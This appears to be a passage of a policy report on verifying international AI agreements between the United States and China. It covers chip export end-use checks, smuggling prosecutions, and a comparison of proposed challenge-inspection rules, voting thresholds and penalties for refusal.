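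The rows with legal penalties all involve a regulator and a company within its jurisdiction. An American court can order Anthropic to produce its records, but it would struggle to enforce the same order against a laboratory in China. A government also would not normally use these powers to expose its own secret training run to a rival.

### Checking chips in China

American checks on exported technology come closer to arms control inspections. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) restricts exports of advanced chips and other sensitive goods. Its officers carry out end-use checks before a sale to see whether the buyer is genuine, or afterwards to see whether the goods are where they should be.

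These visits need the host's consent. Under a 2004 understanding between the United States and China, BIS asks the Chinese Ministry of Commerce for a visit, and the ministry arranges it and accompanies the American officers. If the ministry does not cooperate, the check does not happen. China gets no matching right to see how American companies use their chips.

BIS completes more than a thousand end-use checks a year worldwide, only a small share of them in China. In 2024 it had about a dozen export control officers posted abroad. The checks cover many kinds of goods, so the total is a poor guide to how many AI chips anyone has seen.

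Under a BIS policy memorandum of 7 October 2022, if a host government blocks a check for 60 days, BIS begins the process of adding the company to its Unverified List. Once the company is listed, American exporters face extra paperwork when selling to it and can't use the usual exemptions from licensing. If the government blocks the check for another 60 days, BIS begins the process of adding the company to the Entity List, which can cut it off from American technology.

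BIS added 31 Chinese organisations to the Unverified List on the day it issued the memorandum. In December it removed 25 Chinese organisations from the list after the ministry had cooperated in checking them, and moved nine Russian organisations to the Entity List because Moscow had prevented checks. In August 2023 it removed another 27 Chinese organisations from the Unverified List.

China thus allowed checks when its companies stood to lose supplies, while Russia, already under heavy sanctions, had less to lose. Two countries in the first year of a war are weak evidence, but the result fits the history of special inspections, where weak consequences made it easy to refuse. The penalty also takes effect without a vote or a finding that anyone cheated. A listing as "unverified" means only that BIS could not confirm what it needed to know, so it is a milder accusation than a request for a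 challenge inspection.

BIS has this leverage only because Chinese companies want American goods. In 2025 Chinese regulators discouraged companies from buying some of Nvidia's chips, and a country that no longer needed them would have less reason to admit American officers. The penalty also falls on the company even when its government blocked the visit, so a government that cared more about secrecy than about the company could still refuse.

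The checks are slow by arms control standards. The first 60 days are 12 times as long as the most time a host gets to prepare for a chemical weapons challenge inspection, and more than twice as long as a 29-day training run. Finding the right chips in the right building also does not show who is using them, since someone in another country could be using them over the internet.

### What the smuggling cases show

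End-use checks start with a buyer that BIS knows about, so smugglers can exploit them by inventing one. In August 2025 the US Justice Department charged two people in California with sending advanced Nvidia chips to China through other countries. According to the criminal complaint, a 2023 invoice for more than $28 million named a customer in Singapore. A US export control officer checked after the goods had shipped and could not confirm that the chips had arrived. The customer did not exist at the listed address.

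Other cases began with sales inside the United States. In November 2025 federal prosecutors in Florida charged four people over a scheme that allegedly sent 400 Nvidia A100 chips to China and used a supposed property company as a front. Investigators stopped two more shipments, of newer chips. The next month the Justice Department announced that a Texas company and its owner had pleaded guilty in a case involving at least $160 million of H100 and H200 chips that they had exported or tried to export. Prosecutors said others in the network had replaced Nvidia's labels with those of an invented brand.

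In the largest case, federal prosecutors in New York charged three people in March 2026 with diverting American servers to China that had supposedly gone to a buyer in Southeast Asia. They alleged that the buyer purchased about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025, and that at least $510 million of them went to China within a few weeks in spring 2025. At an assumed price of $50,000 per chip, including its share of the server, $510 million would buy about 10,000 chips. By the earlier estimates, that is enough for a training run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations in under a year.

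These cases show that large quantities of chips can move before anyone notices, so smuggling could leave large gaps in purchase records. The cases can't be used to estimate what share of smuggling the authorities catch, because successful smugglers don't appear in court.

In the New York case, prosecutors alleged that the defendants had filled a warehouse with thousands of non-working replica servers, labelled to look genuine, to deceive the manufacturer's auditors. Inspectors who count chips only by reading serial numbers could be deceived in the same way, so they would also need to switch on a sample of the servers and test the chips inside.

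## Proposed inspection rules for AI agreements

Several authors have drafted rules that would let inspectors into another country's data centers. Most want continuous monitoring at declared sites. They disagree more about who could send inspectors to a site the host has not declared.

### A treaty with an approving vote

The most detailed rules are in *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which accompanies the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In the book, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that AI far more capable than humans would kill everyone. Their draft would ban training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> operations and require states to declare every cluster larger than 16 H100s. A new agency would enforce the treaty under a 15-member Executive Council. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council would have seats but no vetoes, and the other ten seats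 would be elected.

*Article X* of the draft covers challenge inspections:

- Any member can request one, and the Council can also propose one based on the agency's own analysis.
- A majority of the Council must approve it.
- The host must open the site within 24 hours of the agency's call.
- In the meantime, officials from the agency or any member may watch the site and inspect people and vehicles leaving it.
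- Both the host and the country that asked for the inspection must approve the inspectors.
- No country has to accept more than 20 a year, unless a majority of the Council changes the limit.

The host gets much less time than under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which can allow five days. The exit checks are also stricter, since inspectors under the Convention may not search people leaving the site. Searching people closes an obvious route for smuggling out a drive full of model weights, but it might also mean Chinese officials searching Americans outside an American building. The checks don't cover data cables, which could carry the weights away in minutes.

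The draft's biggest change from the Chemical Weapons Convention is the voting rule. The convention lets an inspection go ahead unless three quarters of its council votes to stop it. On a 15-member council, that rule would let an inspection proceed with the support of only four members. The draft requires eight votes in favor, so an abstention has the same effect as a vote against. The draft also doesn't bar the accused party from voting.

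Requiring a majority to approve an inspection helps a suspect with powerful allies. In Syria's case, Greengarden counted 12 likely supporters of a challenge inspection on a council of 41, equivalent to about four on a council of 15. Four would be enough for an inspection to go ahead under the Chemical Weapons Convention's rule, but the draft requires eight. A majority is still possible, since the same council ordered inspections at Barzah by a two-thirds vote.

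The draft also does not make clear whether a government must consult the suspect before requesting a challenge inspection. Under Article XI, a government with a concern notifies the suspect, which has 36 hours to acknowledge the message and five days to explain itself. If the matter remains unresolved, the government may request an inspection. Article X also lets members request one but does not mention consultation. A suspect could argue that consultation must come first, as China, Iran and Russia have argued about the Chemical Weapons Convention. If that argument succeeded, the suspect could have six days' warning instead of one, plus however long the Council took to vote.

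The draft allows up to 20 challenge inspections a year, each based on a suspected violation, whereas the INF Treaty's quotas entitled each side to visits without any suspicion. Twenty is far too few to search for unknown sites, which by Parshall's estimates could take thousands of visits a year in the United States alone. Challenge inspections could therefore only check sites that somebody had already found.

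### A version that either superpower could block

In November 2025 four researchers at MIRI revised the draft as *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Its Executive Council would start with two members, the United States and China, and could approve a challenge inspection only by consensus. The 24-hour deadline and the limit of 20 a year remain.

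The United States or China could therefore block an inspection on its own territory. For these two countries, which matter most, the revision's challenge inspections would in effect be consent-based. The revision would still provide real challenge inspections in other countries if both agreed on the target.

The researchers made the change because they expect both countries to insist on control and because a small council can act quickly. They also rely less on challenge inspections. American and Chinese inspectors would both have to be present at a declared site and approve in writing any training run above 10<sup>22</sup> operations. Each country would run its own verification effort and receive everything the agency learned. These rules would make cheating at declared sites much harder, but they would do little about an undeclared site if the host can veto a visit.

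Neither version sets a specific penalty for refusing inspectors. If the Council finds a violation, it can demand more monitoring, make the state give up AI hardware, call for sanctions or recommend "protective actions", which include sabotage and military strikes. In the revision, the United States or China could veto a finding against itself. Any member could take protective actions on its own if it had credible evidence of forbidden development, and the Council would review them afterwards. A refusal could therefore lead to anything from no penalty to an air strike. That uncertainty might deter some states from refusing, but Iran has kept inspectors out of the sites that Israel and the United States bombed.

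### Triggers that need no accuser

Andersson Sundén and colleagues, who work with the Alva Myrdal Centre's treaty database, propose an AI agency whose challenge inspections would not depend on one state accusing another. The agency's monitoring network would collect data on power grids, chip exports and cloud use, along with readings that operators volunteered. Inspectors would routinely visit the largest facilities and follow up anomalies. Unusual signs of computation would automatically trigger a challenge inspection, because the team thinks states rarely accuse a country backed by a great power.

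This addresses several of the reasons states have avoided challenge inspections. No government would have to reveal its sources or take the blame for a search that found nothing, and a suspect would have no accuser to retaliate against. The proposal does not settle how sensitive the trigger should be or what would happen to a host that refused.

The trigger's sensitivity matters because hidden data centers are probably rare. Suppose the network monitors 10,000 industrial sites, five of which hide data centers, and the trigger flags four of the five. If it also wrongly flags 1% of the other sites each year, inspectors will get about 100 false alarms and four real ones. Cutting that rate to 0.1% would leave about ten false alarms, but a stricter trigger would probably miss more of the hidden data centers.

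False alarms do less harm when a trigger prompts the visit than when an accusation does. If 96% of triggered visits found nothing, a visit would carry little stigma, much like complementary access. But each visit would still cost money and expose a business or a military base to foreigners. A rival might also learn to set off the trigger at a site it wanted to see.

Governments would have to agree in advance on what triggers an inspection, and they would bargain over it as Khrushchev and Washington bargained over whether to allow three inspections or seven. A government could also cheat by staying below a published threshold. If any unexplained load above 10 megawatts triggered an inspection, it could build three sites of seven megawatts each. Random visits to smaller sites would make that riskier.

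Someone would also have to update the trigger as chips became more efficient. The treaty published with the book offers a possible model, since it lets the agency's head change technical thresholds immediately in an emergency. Such a change lapses after 30 days unless the Council approves it.

### Records, resident inspectors and chip supplies

Daley starts from a more modest bargain, in which the United States and China could keep developing AI but would each have to declare in advance any training run above a threshold and let the other monitor it. His joint secretariat, described earlier, would check operators' records against chip inventories. The two governments would agree beforehand on what counted as a significant breach and what the consequences would be.

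Because large runs remain legal, the accusation is milder than it would be under a ban, and a government caught with an undeclared run could more easily declare it late and claim a mistake. Agreeing on consequences in advance also addresses the most common reason inspections went unused. The main uncertainty is how the two governments would run the secretariat. If each had to approve every request for access, either could protect itself by refusing, as in MIRI's revision.

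AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) proposes "whole-lab inspection", in which American and Chinese inspectors would be permanently stationed inside each other's leading AI companies. They could question employees, examine hardware and read internal messages, code and records of chip use, but they could not change anything. The article compares them to the American and Russian inspectors who counted warheads at each other's bases. Because access to known companies would be permanent, neither country would need to make an accusation to inspect them. Finding hidden projects would depend on chip sales records, satellite images and electricity data.

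*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes an International AI Agency that would check how each country regulates its most advanced AI. Countries without its certification could not import advanced chips. Inspections of data centers would come last, after governments had learned to test models together and monitor common safeguards. Belfield notes that a chip cutoff should be easier to enforce than nuclear export controls because many steps in making AI chips involve only one to three companies, while each product on the nuclear suppliers' control list has 6 to 59 manufacturers.

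The American end-use checks in China suggest that this kind of pressure can work on a country that needs the chips. It would have little effect on the United States, whose companies design most of the leading ones.

Wasil and colleagues list periodic visits, permanent monitoring and challenge inspections as options. They would also send inspectors to chip factories and developers' offices. They leave open who would order a visit, how countries would share control of the agency and how it would punish violations. They suggest only that penalties should be proportionate, with a weaker response to small-scale smuggling than to a forbidden training run.

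| Proposal | Who can start a visit to an undeclared site | Who can block it | Penalty for refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty published with the book | A member or the Council, using the agency's analysis | Eight of 15 Council members, by not voting for it | None specified |
| MIRI's revision | The same | The United States or China | None specified |
| Alva Myrdal Centre team | An automatic trigger or a member | No one, if the trigger is binding | None specified |
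| Daley | A joint secretariat | Depends on how the two governments run it | Agreed in advance |
| Whole-lab inspection | No set procedure | The host | Export controls or sabotage |

### One unexplained building

Suppose American satellites spot new power lines and a row of chillers at an unlisted building in western China. The building seems to use about 20 megawatts day and night, enough to run and cool roughly 12,500 H100s. That many chips could complete a training run of 10<sup>24</sup> operations in just over two days and one of 10<sup>26</sup> in about 230 days. The building might instead be a bitcoin mine hidden from the Chinese government, which banned mining in 2021.

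Under the treaty published with the book, Washington would need eight votes for an inspection. China would presumably vote against it and Russia might too, leaving 13 members who could supply those votes. If Washington won, inspectors could enter 24 hours later. China could hardly remove more than 1,500 servers and all the cooling equipment in that time, so the inspectors could probably tell whether the building was a data center. Showing what it had computed would be much harder. If China first got five days to explain itself, it could complete two runs of 10<sup>24</sup> operations before anyone entered.

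Under MIRI's revision, China could veto the inspection. The United States could then impose sanctions, threaten force or do nothing. A veto would look suspicious, but China could say it was protecting a military site, and the United States would probably want to keep the option of using the same excuse.

An automatic trigger would send inspectors without a vote, but only if the network detected the building. The network would get its grid data from Chinese utilities, which might omit the building. Wasil and colleagues point out that a cheater could also put a data center inside a power plant, so that its electricity never passed through the grid. The American satellite images might then be the only evidence. If Washington handed them over, it would again be making an accusation, though less publicly.

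Daley's secretariat could check the building against the chip inventory and ask China why the site is missing from it, which may make this the easiest design to use for a first request. Inspectors living inside Chinese AI companies would not see the building, but they might notice that engineers had disappeared or that chips had left a known site. Sales records would not settle the matter while about a million chips worldwide remained unaccounted for.

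Belfield's agency could threaten China's certification. That would matter if China still wanted foreign chips, but much less if domestic chips filled the building.

If Chinese satellites found the same building in Nevada, Beijing would ask for an inspection. Britain and France might join the United States in opposing the request, in which case Beijing would need eight votes from the other 12 members. The building could be a classified computing center unrelated to AI training, and American officials would have strong reasons to keep Chinese inspectors out. MIRI's revision would let them do so, but an automatic trigger would not. That is probably why the United States would resist an automatic trigger, even though it would like to use one against China.

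Managed access could help in both countries because the main question, whether a building holds thousands of AI chips, is simple. Inspectors can answer it by walking through the building, counting the racks and testing a small sample, without reading any software. The treaty published with the book has no rules for managed access. It asks inspectors only to take "absolute care" with secrets and to report only relevant information to the Council, and an American or Chinese general would want much stronger protection.

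### What follows a refusal

Under the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, if Iran and the IAEA could not agree on access to a suspected site within 14 days, an eight-member commission could decide the matter with five votes. The United States, Britain, France, Germany and the European Union could therefore outvote Iran, Russia and China. The process could take 24 days, which is far too long for AI, but it shows that requiring a vote to approve an inspection can work if the suspected country and its allies lack the votes to block it.

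The deal also let a participant bring back UN sanctions without Russia or China being able to veto them. Britain, France and Germany used this power in 2025, and the sanctions returned that September. An automatic penalty can get around a veto, but the host may accept the penalty rather than comply, as Iran has so far.

Those votes were easier to arrange because only Iran was under inspection. In an AI agreement, the United States and China would each want a council that could overrule the other. A penalty that either side could apply alone would avoid this problem. If one side refused an inspection, for example, the other might be allowed to stop chip exports or suspend some of its own limits. However, one bad refusal could end the whole agreement.

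### Dual use, pay and speed

Andersson Sundén and colleagues point out that AI chips, unlike the weapons in their database, have many legitimate uses. The same cluster can train a medical model or a cyberweapon, so inspectors might have to judge whether a capability is dangerous, whereas a chemist testing for sarin only has to find out whether it is present.

An agreement can avoid much of this by limiting something inspectors can count. Whether a run exceeded 10<sup>24</sup> operations is a question of fact that doesn't depend on what the model is for. Chemical and nuclear inspectors also deal with dual-use plants, since the ingredients of nerve agents have civilian uses and enriched uranium can fuel a reactor. But a count is only a loose measure of danger, so a harmless run could exceed the limit while a dangerous one stayed below it.

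Pay is a more practical problem. The team says IAEA and OPCW inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at leading AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million. The OPCW also loses expertise because it limits most staff to seven years. An AI inspector who expects to need another job might hesitate to upset a potential employer.

Governments could afford to pay inspectors more. A hundred inspectors at $1 million each would cost $100 million a year, about 2% of the price of 100,000 chips at the $50,000 per chip assumed earlier. Technicians, rather than leading AI researchers, could do many of the jobs, such as counting chips, checking seals and reading meters. AI Frontiers suggests that AI agents could search company records for inspectors, although both governments would then have to trust the agents.

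The Lowy Institute's *AI needs trust* (2026) proposes enlisting countries without leading AI companies, such as Australia, because they have no laboratories to favour and less use for a rival's secrets. It acknowledges that Beijing would not regard an American ally as neutral. Inspectors from several such countries might be easier to accept, but they would still need expertise concentrated in the United States and China.

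The third difference is speed. Andersson Sundén and colleagues say that the chemical convention's 1997 procedures still largely work, whereas AI capabilities change every 6 to 24 months. Revising a treaty can be slow. The chemical convention's members first added chemicals to its control lists in November 2019, more than a year and a half after attackers used a Novichok nerve agent in Salisbury, England. The treaty published with the book would let technical staff make temporary changes, which would help. But under MIRI's revision, either the United States or China could veto a change once the 30 days were up, so the rules could still fall behind.

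### The case against inspecting rivals

Some critics think verification between rivals is not ready. As AI Frontiers describes their argument, governments will accept monitoring only if it protects their secrets, but the technology for doing that cannot yet withstand tampering by a determined state. A government could fake its records of computing work, extract secret keys from chips or use lasers to alter the data inside them.

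Whole-lab inspection is meant to avoid this by giving up most of the secrecy. AI Frontiers argues that this would do little damage because employees change jobs, researchers publish their work and foreign spies can steal the rest. This is the weakest part of its case, because a spy has to find each secret and risks getting caught, while a resident inspector would have legal access to everything every day. The argument also would not persuade armed forces that use the same models or data centers. Coe and Vaynman's model suggests that fear of exposing military weaknesses is the usual obstacle to such agreements.

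Others object to the limits that inspectors would enforce. President Trump has resisted calls to slow AI development because he thinks a slowdown would help China catch up, according to the Associated Press's *US Proposes AI Incident Alert System in Talks With China, Bessent Says* (2026). No voting rule can persuade a government to accept such limits if it expects to win the race. But in July 2026, more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies asked the American government to support international work on the tools needed to slow automated AI development, and OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the message.

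Carnegie Endowment (2026) favours exchanges about safety between the United States and China. The two countries could share tests and safeguards or, if that seemed too risky, discuss their general approaches to testing. Such exchanges expose far fewer secrets than inspections and could begin without an inspectorate, but neither government would learn from them whether the other had a hidden training run.

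### What China might accept

China's government does not appear to have published a position on AI inspections, but it has shown interest in talks. According to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities of the Coming U.S.-China AI* (2026), China announced an AI dialogue as a formal result of the May 2026 summit between Trump and Xi Jinping, while the United States issued no matching statement.

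In September the United States proposed to China that the two countries alert each other to AI incidents affecting national security. As of the next day, Beijing had not said whether it would accept, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026). In November Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen that humans should stay in charge of major military decisions involving AI. Neither government has explained how that will work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026).

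Researchers have gone further than their governments on verification. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026), who include the Chinese scholars Lu Chuanying and Wang Dong, discuss verification based on oversight, technical proofs and infrastructure. They call for research on methods that both countries could trust and say acceptable arrangements will need more testing and the involvement of public authorities. The paper is evidence that Chinese experts are willing to discuss verification, but it does not commit the Chinese government to anything.

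China's record in other negotiations gives a better idea of the terms it might seek. Late in the test-ban talks in 1996, it won a change that raised the votes needed for an on-site inspection from a simple majority to 30 of 51. It also holds that members must exhaust consultation before demanding a chemical inspection, which would make those inspections harder to start. China would probably prefer an approving vote with a high threshold, or the veto in MIRI's revision, to an automatic trigger. The United States might privately prefer the same once Chinese inspectors could request access to American sites.
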